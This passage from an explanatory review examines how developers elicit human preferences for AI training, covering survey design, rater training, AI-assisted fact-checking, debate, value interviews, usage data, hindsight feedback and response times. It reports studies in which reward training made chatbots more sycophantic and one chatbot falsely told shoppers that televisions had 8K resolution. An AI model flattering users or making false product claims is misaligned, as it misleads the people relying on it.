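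A survey about birds in oil ponds that followed this approach would first ask people what matters to them, such as the number of deaths, the survival of the species and the cost to households. It would then explain the possible levels of each, ask people to weigh the swings between those levels, and convert the result into money only at the end. People would not have to do all of this in their heads to answer one question.

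Each extra step gives the designer another way to influence the answer. In 1988 Martin Weber, Franz Eisenführ and Detlof von Winterfeldt found that people give an attribute more total weight when a survey splits it into parts. Listing bird deaths and species survival separately might therefore make wildlife seem more important relative to cost.

John Payne, James Bettman and David Schkade proposed a "building code" for such surveys in *Measuring Constructed Preferences* (1999). Even without an existing preference to check the answers against, researchers can look for faults in how people form their preferences, such as overlooking some of their own goals, and design the questions to prevent those faults.

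More recent guidance strongly emphasizes truthful answers. In *Contemporary Guidance for Stated Preference Studies*, Johnston, Boyle and colleagues (2017) set out to replace the 1993 government panel's recommendations on contingent valuation, which many evaluators still treated as the main standard. They criticize later guidelines for allowing questions that ask people to name any amount they would pay, because these give people no reason to answer truthfully. A common alternative is to ask people whether they would vote for a program at a stated cost, and to tell them that their answers could affect the decision.

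This gives people a reason to be honest but doesn't help them judge the program. An honest voter may have no idea whether saving 20,000 birds is a lot, and may take the stated cost as a hint about what the program is worth. Johnston and colleagues also recommend describing the current situation and the proposed change clearly, and testing the survey on people before using it. These steps are more relevant to evaluability, because interviews with test respondents can show which numbers mean nothing to them.

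Another common format is the *choice experiment*, in which people choose between programs that differ on several attributes, usually many times in a row. This lets them compare levels and gradually learn the range of each attribute. However, some people ignore some attributes to make the task easier, and the range the researcher chose can influence their choices.

In AI training, telling people that their answers matter may also lead them to override their own judgments to teach the system norms they think it should follow. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, cite experiments in which people who believed they were training an AI system sometimes did this.

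### Training raters and rewording questions

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested whether developers can get people to answer the way a learning method assumes they do. Their participants compared short routes taken by a delivery vehicle in a simple computer game. The vehicle lost a point for each move, and gained a point for each coin and 50 for reaching its destination.

People can reasonably compare the routes in at least two ways. They can add up the points the vehicle earned along each route, which researchers call the *partial return*, or they can judge how far its moves fell short of the best available ones, which is called *regret*. A vehicle that collects coins while driving away from its destination can have both a high partial return and high regret. A learning method that assumes people use one standard will misinterpret the answers of those who use the other.

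The researchers tried to move people toward each standard in several ways and compared their answers with those of a control group:

| What the researchers changed | Shift toward partial return | Shift toward regret |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed the relevant number beside each route | Yes (p < .01) | Yes (p < .01) |
| Taught people to work it out themselves | Yes (p < .01) | Yes (p < .01) |
| Taught them in one game, then tested them in another | Yes (p < .01) | No |
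| Reworded the question | Yes (p < .05) | Not significant |

The reworded questions asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" or reflected "better decision-making", while the control group was asked only which path they preferred. In a version of the game that involved chance, a wording designed to produce a third standard instead moved people significantly toward the regret standard, so developers should test a new wording before relying on it.

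Bringing people's answers into line with the method usually improved the learned rewards, but not always. People who learned to add up points followed that standard closely, but the rewards learned from their answers performed comparatively poorly. The samples were also small, with nine or ten people in each group except in the experiment that displayed the numbers, which had about 40.

The researchers wanted to change how people express their values without changing the values themselves. They could be fairly confident that the values stayed the same in this game because they had told everyone how many points each outcome was worth. Nobody can give annotators such a table for how candid a chatbot should be with a frightened patient, so training them to follow a standard could replace their own view with the developer's.

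Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that developers could collect answers to both questions. In their example, partial return shows that winning a lottery is better than losing it, while regret shows that buying the ticket was a bad decision. A developer could similarly ask annotators which response has better content and which shows better judgment about what to say.

### AI help with judging accuracy

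Accuracy is often hard for raters to judge because checking it takes time and knowledge. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested several forms of AI help at Google DeepMind. Raters decided whether individual sentences written by the company's Gemini models were accurate. The AI assistant searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict, and the researchers varied which of these outputs the raters saw.

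The main results concern 280 sentences on which the assistant was unsure of its own verdict:

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and a verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |

Quotations helped raters when the assistant was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Adding the assistant's reasoning and verdict helped raters even more when the assistant was right but misled them when it was wrong, so the addition didn't significantly improve accuracy overall.

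Verdicts were most accurate when the AI decided the sentences it was confident about and groups of people with quotations decided the rest. This method got 91.3% of the verdicts correct, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone.

By a later round, raters had gained experience. Those without help were considerably better than before, and quotations no longer improved accuracy. Showing raters the assistant's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them significantly worse. A developer who tested the assistant only on new raters would have missed these changes.

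Quotations help people spot false claims, but they don't show whether a response has more errors than usual. To address evaluability, the assistant would also have to report how many errors similar responses contain.

Critiques can also draw people toward the same answer. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a small trial in which four people rated a research paper after reading the same AI-written critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The critique may have corrected some mistakes, or it may have anchored their ratings. Four ratings are too few to tell which, but a developer shouldn't treat closer agreement as proof of better judgment.

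Showing people two opposing arguments might reduce this risk. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development. One group then read a debate in which two copies of an AI model each defended one statement, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028). Another group instead questioned a single AI adviser that might be defending either statement, and their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

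Even after the debate, people did only a little better than guessing. Those who read a debate also started from a lower level than those who had an adviser, so they had more room to improve, and comparing the two changes doesn't show how much better debate is. Jain and colleagues found no benefit from showing raters two opposing AI verdicts, but they used a different task and only one round of argument.

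Another approach is to have people critique an answer and then critique the critique. In an experiment from *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), an AI model answered 46% of mathematics problems correctly. People who critiqued its answers reached 53% accuracy, and those who judged critiques reached 56%. This may work because finding a flaw in an argument is easier than solving the problem, but many questions about values, unlike mathematics problems, don't have correct answers.

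### Interviews about values

An interview can help when the unclear part of a question is a word like "honesty". Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, had the AI model GPT-4 interview 500 Americans about how a chatbot should respond to difficult requests, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. The procedure works as follows:

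1. The participant says what the chatbot should consider. The first answer is often a slogan or a rule.
2. The interviewer asks what good thing the rule protects, or what the participant paid attention to in a similar choice of their own. If they can't think of one, it asks about someone they admire.
3. GPT-4 summarizes the answers on a *values card*, which lists what to pay attention to when acting on the value. The participant can edit it.
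4. The participant reads short stories, also written by GPT-4, about people who move from one value to another, and says whether each person became wiser.
5. The researchers combine these votes into a *moral graph*, a map of which values participants consider wiser in which situations.

The cards can distinguish meanings that an importance rating would combine. One card about honesty focuses on matching each claim to the strength of the evidence, while another focuses on how the listener might misunderstand. Two people who rate honesty at 95 out of 100 might choose different cards.

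About 97% of participants completed a card, and 89.1% felt that the process represented them well. These figures are encouraging for a process that typically took 15 minutes, but people might also approve of a well-written card that is only roughly right. *AI and My Values* (2026) describes a stricter check, in which participants compared profiles of their values without knowing where each came from. Some profiles came from their questionnaire answers, some came from an AI model's reading of their conversations, and some were deliberate opposites. If people accept the opposite profile just as readily, their approval is weak evidence that a profile is accurate.

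The votes on wisdom have a similar weakness. GPT-4 wrote each story to make the move from one value to another seem like a plausible gain in wisdom, so participants may be judging the story more than the values. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model's biases could affect the result. Researchers could test this by showing some participants a story with the move reversed. If a majority endorses the move in each version, the votes would be weak evidence of which value people consider wiser.

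The cards also don't show how much of one thing a person would give up for another. A card can show that someone wants a chatbot to admit uncertainty, but not how much longer they would let an answer become to include every caveat. Swing weighting could measure that tradeoff after the interview has clarified what the person means. Several of the same researchers have continued this work in *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which proposes using richer models of value to align institutions as well as AI systems.

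### Helping people judge without deciding for them

The main objection to all these methods is that helping people judge an attribute may also change what they want. A customer who learns the range of cleaning rates may start to want a purifier near the top of it. A participant who spends 15 minutes discussing honesty with a chatbot may leave with a different view of it.

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) provides evidence that conversation can have this effect. The researchers asked 200 American adults to write advice for people facing real dilemmas. For one dilemma, some participants first talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers instructed the models to help people think without recommending a decision, and named no values in the instructions. The other participants read a fixed list of considerations written by AI models.

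Afterward, participants who had talked with a model gave relatively more priority to personal values, such as achievement and power, than those who had read the list. The effects were small to moderate (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations). How people perceived the models didn't predict whose priorities shifted, so asking people whether an interviewer seemed fair may not reveal its influence.

By the next dilemma, which nobody discussed with a model, the difference had almost disappeared. But if a developer trains a system on answers collected right after the conversation, even a temporary shift in people's priorities could have a lasting effect on the system. Asking the same questions again a few days later would help detect such a shift.

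Defenders of these methods reply that no neutral question exists. When a question leaves out the range, context still influences the answer, because people use whatever reference point is available, such as the size of an ice cream cup. Gregory and colleagues accept this when they compare survey designers to architects.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the original question was neutral, but some influences are still more acceptable than others. Telling customers the true range of cleaning rates gives them a fact they can check and would probably want to know, whereas telling them only about the weakest purifiers, to make an average one look impressive, takes advantage of their ignorance.

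Developers can also test whether information helps people judge or changes what they want. They could give two groups different but accurate ranges and use swing weighting to work out how much each group would pay for an extra cubic meter of clean air. If the range only helps people judge, the two amounts should be similar, just as both of Ana's tables imply that a minute is worth $10. A large difference would mean the choice of range affects the trade-off.

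Some answers will probably still depend on the question. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* suggests that if an annotator prefers one response in 75% of contexts, a developer can reasonably train on this as a weak preference, provided the variation reflects considerations that matter and not details like the order of the responses. But the percentage depends on which contexts the developer includes. If the annotator prefers the response in 90% of side-by-side comparisons but only 60% of separate ratings, an equal mix gives 75%, while a mix with twice as many comparisons as ratings gives 80%.

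## Evidence from choices, behaviour and later experience

Besides asking people what they value, a developer can look at what they choose, how they use a product, how quickly they decide and how satisfied they are later. Each of these adds information that ratings leave out. But someone who can't judge an air purifier's cleaning rate when rating the purifier may not be able to judge it when buying or using one either.

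### Choices compared with written instructions

A person can tell an AI agent what they want by writing it an instruction or by showing it their past choices. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared these two methods in a study of 267 American adults. Each person made 13 choices between two lotteries, then wrote an instruction for an AI agent with those choices still in view. Later they made 13 more choices between similar lotteries. An AI's choices could determine their bonus, so they had a reason to write a useful instruction.

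For each person, Ellis and Huang gave the model Claude Opus 4.5 different information and counted how many of the later choices it predicted:

| What the AI received | Later choices it predicted |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instruction | 71% |
| An instruction that an AI wrote from the person's choices | 73% |
| The person's 13 choices | 74% |

The AI was slightly but clearly more accurate with people's choices than with their own instructions (p < .001). Two informative choices, such as those between lotteries with similar average payments, were enough to match the instruction. Two easy choices raised accuracy only to 68%, presumably because most people answer those the same way. A standard economic model of risk-taking did about as well as the AI when Ellis and Huang fitted it to the same choices (75%).

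Ellis and Huang conclude that people struggle to put their preferences into words. The AI-written instructions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the human ones, and predicted later choices almost as well as people's earlier choices did. The AI wrote its instructions from those earlier choices, so this result shows that words can express the information in the choices, but not that people knew it and failed to write it down. The quality of the AI writer also mattered. When GPT-5.4 both wrote the instructions and made the predictions, accuracy was 71%, no better than with people's own instructions.

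People's choices gave better predictions for 46% of them, their own instruction for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Ellis and Huang had also asked people which of the two should guide an AI acting for them. Among those without a tie, 56% picked the better predictor, which is not significantly more than chance.

Luck probably explains part of both results. The two sets of predictions differed on only about three of a person's 13 later choices, so one or two questions could decide which did better. For many of the 28%, choices might have done better on another set of lotteries, and nobody could have foreseen that. The people who picked their instruction provide stronger evidence that people misjudge the two methods. On average they expected their instruction to do better than their choices, but in that group the choices did better.

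The test also favoured choices as evidence, because success meant predicting more choices of the same type. If someone wrote "never risk getting nothing" and then took such a risk, the instruction counted as wrong, even if the person would stand by it.

Lotteries are also unusually easy to compare. People saw each pair with five summary statistics, including the average payment and the chance of winning the top prize. Chatbot answers don't come with a count of their false claims, so choices between them may understate how much a person cares about accuracy. The instruction "put accuracy first" would at least show that they care about it.

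### How much one person's data can show

People's inconsistency limits what anyone can learn from their choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of AI responses and judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons.

As a rough calculation, suppose each answer matches the person's usual preference with probability 0.8, and the errors are independent. Two answers to the same question would then agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and even a perfect model of these people would predict only about 80% of their answers. The true limit could be somewhat different, because the sample is small and people could also answer "about the same".

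Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LiteraryTaste*, surveyed 60 people about their reading tastes, then had each choose between two short passages of creative writing 100 times. A model trained on 90 of a person's choices predicted the other ten with 75.8% accuracy. Accuracy was about 70% with 15 training choices and was still rising at 90 choices.

These figures are probably too high. Chung and colleagues tested the model on the ten held-back choices after each of ten rounds of training and kept the best score. A model that guessed at random after every round would average about 74% by that method. Real rounds of training resemble one another, so the inflation was probably smaller, but a simpler model without this advantage reached only about 62%.

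Models that used the survey answers scored between 50% and 63%. Chung and colleagues suggest that the survey may have asked too little, that 60 people may be too few to learn from, or that stated tastes may conflict with choices. The passages may also have been too short. The survey asked how important a gripping plot was, but a 150-word passage has little room for one, so choices between passages could reveal little about how much people value plot.

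A much larger test of personal data is a follow-up to PRISM. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, brought back 530 participants from 52 countries after two years. Each talked with four versions of a small language model without knowing which was which. The participants began by choosing the best of four first responses to the same message:

| Version of the model | Share of first choices |
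|---|---|
| Trained on ratings, with adjustments for each person | 31.8% |
| Trained on everyone's ratings together | 28.5% |
| No extra training | 22.0% |
| No extra training, but given a profile of the person | 17.7% |

Most of the improvement came from learning what people in general liked. The extra benefit of personal training was borderline significant for the first response. After longer conversations, it made no significant difference to which model people ranked first, although it raised ratings by about 1.5 points out of 100. Chen and colleagues found similar results when they added people's written requests to a general model.

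People's broad wishes seem to have changed little in the meantime. When Kirk and colleagues showed participants their own 2023 statements about how AI should behave, 92% agreed that the statements still reflected their preferences. But agreeing with one's own words is easy, and nearly half edited their statement when given the chance. A person can also want honest and concise answers for years and still be unsure which of two responses is better.

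### Choices follow what people notice

Developers sometimes check ratings against choices, which works poorly if the same visible features influence both. In the PRISM follow-up, each extra 100 characters in a first response multiplied its odds of being chosen by 1.57, enough to raise a 25% chance to about 34%. People chose the model with a written profile significantly less often than the unmodified model, but it also gave the shortest responses, and the difference was no longer significant once Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length. Its poor result is therefore weak evidence about whether a written profile is useful.

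Kirk and colleagues had another AI model score the conversations for several traits and found that participants also rewarded flattery. At a given length, each extra point of sycophancy on a ten-point scale was associated with a rating 2.2 points higher out of 100. The effect of concrete, specific content was about twice as large, so people were not responding only to style. But training on people's ratings made the models more sycophantic as well as more specific. A developer who checked the result against people's choices would have seen an improvement.

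One advantage of usage data is that people produce it in ordinary life, usually while looking at one response or one video at a time, but it can also reflect impulse. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, give the example of a party guest who finishes a bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest wants more, when the guest would prefer the host to take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, the guest would probably welcome a refill.

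In their model, a user has a thoughtful self, who decides whether to visit a platform and when the visit should end, and an impulsive self, who sometimes carries on regardless. Let n be the average number of items the thoughtful self wants to see, and m the average number the user then watches on impulse. Each wanted item is worth v, and each item of either kind takes time that would be worth W elsewhere. Then:

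- session length = n + m
- benefit to the user = n × (v − W) − m × W

If each item has an 80% chance of tempting the user into another, m is 0.8 / (1 − 0.8) = 4. With v = 2 and W = 1, a platform could see the following:

| Videos on offer | n | m | Session length | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original selection | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More worthwhile | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| More tempting | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |

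Both changes lengthen the session from five videos to nine, so no one can tell from session length which one the platform has made. If m rose above 5, the benefit would become negative and the thoughtful self would stop visiting. The platform would see sessions grow steadily longer until the user suddenly left.

In this model, a user's decision to come back is better evidence of benefit than a long session, although it shows only that the benefit is above zero. This inference also requires users to predict correctly how a visit will go. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the thoughtful self's preferences are the ones that count, which usage data cannot establish.

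Impulse is a different problem from low evaluability, because the guest may know exactly how little the last chips are worth and eat them anyway. Both problems can distort usage data. Someone who keeps returning to a chatbot for medical advice may enjoy the conversation and also be unable to tell that the advice is poor.

The PRISM follow-up suggests that behavior can differ greatly from what people say. In 72% of cases, people would pay most for the model they rated highest. But behavioral measures, such as which model people wrote to first and how much they wrote, matched the favorite from their explicit answers only 30% to 39% of the time, compared with about 25% by chance. However, Kirk and colleagues had asked people to talk to all four models, so these measures are a poor guide to behavior in ordinary use.

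### Judgments after the outcome is known

Ratings given after people know how things turned out can reveal problems that immediate ratings miss. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a shopping chatbot. The shopper needs a certain feature, such as 8K resolution in a television. The chatbot can see the features of three products, but the shopper has to ask about them.

Liang and colleagues trained one version of the chatbot on feedback given straight after the conversation. They trained another by *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation*, in which the feedback comes after a simulated purchase, when the shopper knows whether the product has the feature. During training, a language model played the shopper and gave the feedback for both versions. Then 200 people tried one version or the other:

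| | Immediate feedback | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Decisions people regretted | 64% | 23% |

Choosing a product without the feature had a value of −1, and buying nothing had a value of 0. Choosing a suitable product had a higher value the closer its price was to that of the cheapest suitable one. People rated the two chatbots almost equally at first, although one led them to much worse purchases. In one example, that chatbot falsely said that two televisions had 8K resolution.

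The study shows that later judgments can expose false information, but it tested a favorable case. The television's lack of 8K resolution was hidden but easy to evaluate, since anyone who learned of it could see that the television failed the requirement. The researchers also told people what they needed, so nobody had to work out how much resolution was worth to them. The feedback in training came from a language model, so the study doesn't show how well the method would work with feedback from real shoppers.

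Outside an experiment, people often can't judge the outcome either. The owner of an air purifier will learn how noisy it is, but may never notice how clean the air has become. Later satisfaction is usually a separate evaluation, as it was with the loudspeakers. In the shopping study, people who bought nothing received no further information, so anyone the chatbot had talked out of a suitable television would never have learned of the mistake.

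Owners could judge the outcome more easily if they were told how much dust their purifier has removed and how much similar ones remove. Liang and colleagues propose simulating outcomes, because letting real people suffer bad outcomes is costly and can be unethical. A simulation can be wrong, but they argue that a chatbot gains nothing by raising false hopes if the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what it told the shopper.

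### Response time

Response time could help to show how strong a preference is, because people usually decide faster when they have a strong one. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses a model in which evidence for one option or the other builds up until it reaches a threshold. In this model:

strength of preference ∝ average choice / average decision time

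A choice counts as +1 for the first option and −1 for the second. Suppose a customer sees each of two pairs of purifiers ten times and always chooses the first purifier in the pair. The average choice is 1 for both pairs, so the choices alone don't show which preference is stronger. If the customer takes two seconds on average for one pair and four for the other, the formula makes the preference in the faster pair twice as strong.

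Decision times add little information when preferences are weak and the most when they are strong, because people with strong preferences choose the same option almost every time. In simulations based on three real datasets of choices and response times, a system that used both identified a person's best option more reliably than one that used choices alone.

The advantage also has theoretical support. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that a model can't learn to adapt to every new person's values if it sees only examples of that person's choices between two options, but can if it also sees response times that follow a model of this kind. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) gives a training method in which small errors in modeling the times don't bias the learned reward.

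Results with real ratings of AI text are less encouraging. *ResponseRank* used response times to rank each annotator's preferences by strength. On artificial data, it matched standard training with 61% to 83% as many comparisons. But on a dataset from 227 human annotators, response times were not a useful signal. The annotators had also answered extra questions and explained their choices, which may have hidden any relationship between response time and preference strength. Agreement between annotators was a better sign of strength and raised accuracy on a separate test by 3 percentage points.

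Evaluability also makes response times harder to interpret. A customer may take a long time to choose between two cleaning rates because they hardly care which is higher, or because they care a great deal but can't tell how much the difference matters. If the system treats every slow choice as a weak preference, it will give cleaning too little weight, just as it would with ratings. Comparing response times before and after customers learn what the rates mean could help. If they decide faster afterward, difficulty evaluating the rates probably caused some of the delay.

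### Fitting one set of values to several sources

Transport researchers have long combined what people say with what they do. *Mobility Behaviour of Immigrants in Canada* (2026) applies a method that Moshe Ben-Akiva and Takayuki Morikawa published in 1990 to the real trips and hypothetical choices of 100 people. The hypothetical choices included shared electric bikes and scooters, which were not among the options in the data on real trips. The method assumes that people weigh time and cost the same way in both sources, but allows one source to be noisier:

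value in hypothetical choices = μ × value in real choices

If μ is less than 1, the hypothetical choices contain more random error. The researcher estimates μ together with the weights, so the noisier answers can still help estimate the weights without distorting the scale.

This correction is not enough when one attribute is hard to evaluate. Suppose a developer has three sources of evidence on what people want from an air purifier, and works out from each how much one unit of cleaning is worth compared with one unit of quietness:

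| Source | Value of cleaning relative to quietness |
|---|---|
| Ratings by shoppers who saw one purifier | 0.33 |
| Choices by shoppers who saw two | 1.33 |
| Satisfaction of owners after six months | 0.17 |

Changing μ would multiply the values of cleaning and quietness by the same number, leaving their ratio unchanged. The three ratios differ, so no choice of μ can reconcile them. The developer needs a separate error model for each source, with its own sensitivity to cleaning. If people judge quietness equally well in all three, the model is:

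ratio in a source = true ratio × sensitivity to cleaning in that source

At least two explanations fit the evidence perfectly:

| Explanation | True ratio | Sensitivity in ratings | Sensitivity in choices | Sensitivity in later satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners care about clean air but can't feel the difference | 1.67 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Shoppers exaggerate how much cleaning will matter | 0.17 | 2 | 8 | 1 |

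An extra unit of cleaning is worth more than an extra unit of quietness under the first explanation, but a sixth as much under the second. Averaging the three ratios would give 0.61, which neither explanation supports. This is the identification problem again, so more data of the same kinds would not help the developer choose between the explanations.

To test the first explanation, the developer could tell a random half of the owners how much dust their purifier has removed compared with similar ones, then ask all of them how satisfied they are. If cleaning affects satisfaction much more among the owners who were told, that explanation becomes more likely, provided the information didn't change what they wanted. Medical tests could show whether cleaner air had improved anyone's health. But neither the experiment nor the medical tests can settle whether a benefit should count if the owner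 never notices it.

Collecting all three kinds of evidence from the same people also helps. *Combining stated and revealed preferences* (2025) shows that, under certain assumptions, a researcher who has both hypothetical answers and real choices from the same people can work out how a change would affect their choices, even if the answers are biased. If the two kinds of data come from separate groups, the researcher can generally find only a range of possible effects.

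A developer could also give a language model all the evidence and let it decide, but the result then depends on the model. When Ellis and Huang gave an AI both a person's choices and that person's written instruction, the choices sometimes implied a different lottery from the instruction. Claude Opus 4.5 followed the instruction in 67% of these conflicts, and GPT-5.4 in 49%. Ellis and Huang suggest that the models differ because of their training, but they did not test this.

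A conflict between these sources at least shows the developer that there is a problem. If people can't recognize false medical claims when they rate answers, choose between them or look back on them later, all three sources will give accuracy too little weight, and the developer will see no conflict between them.
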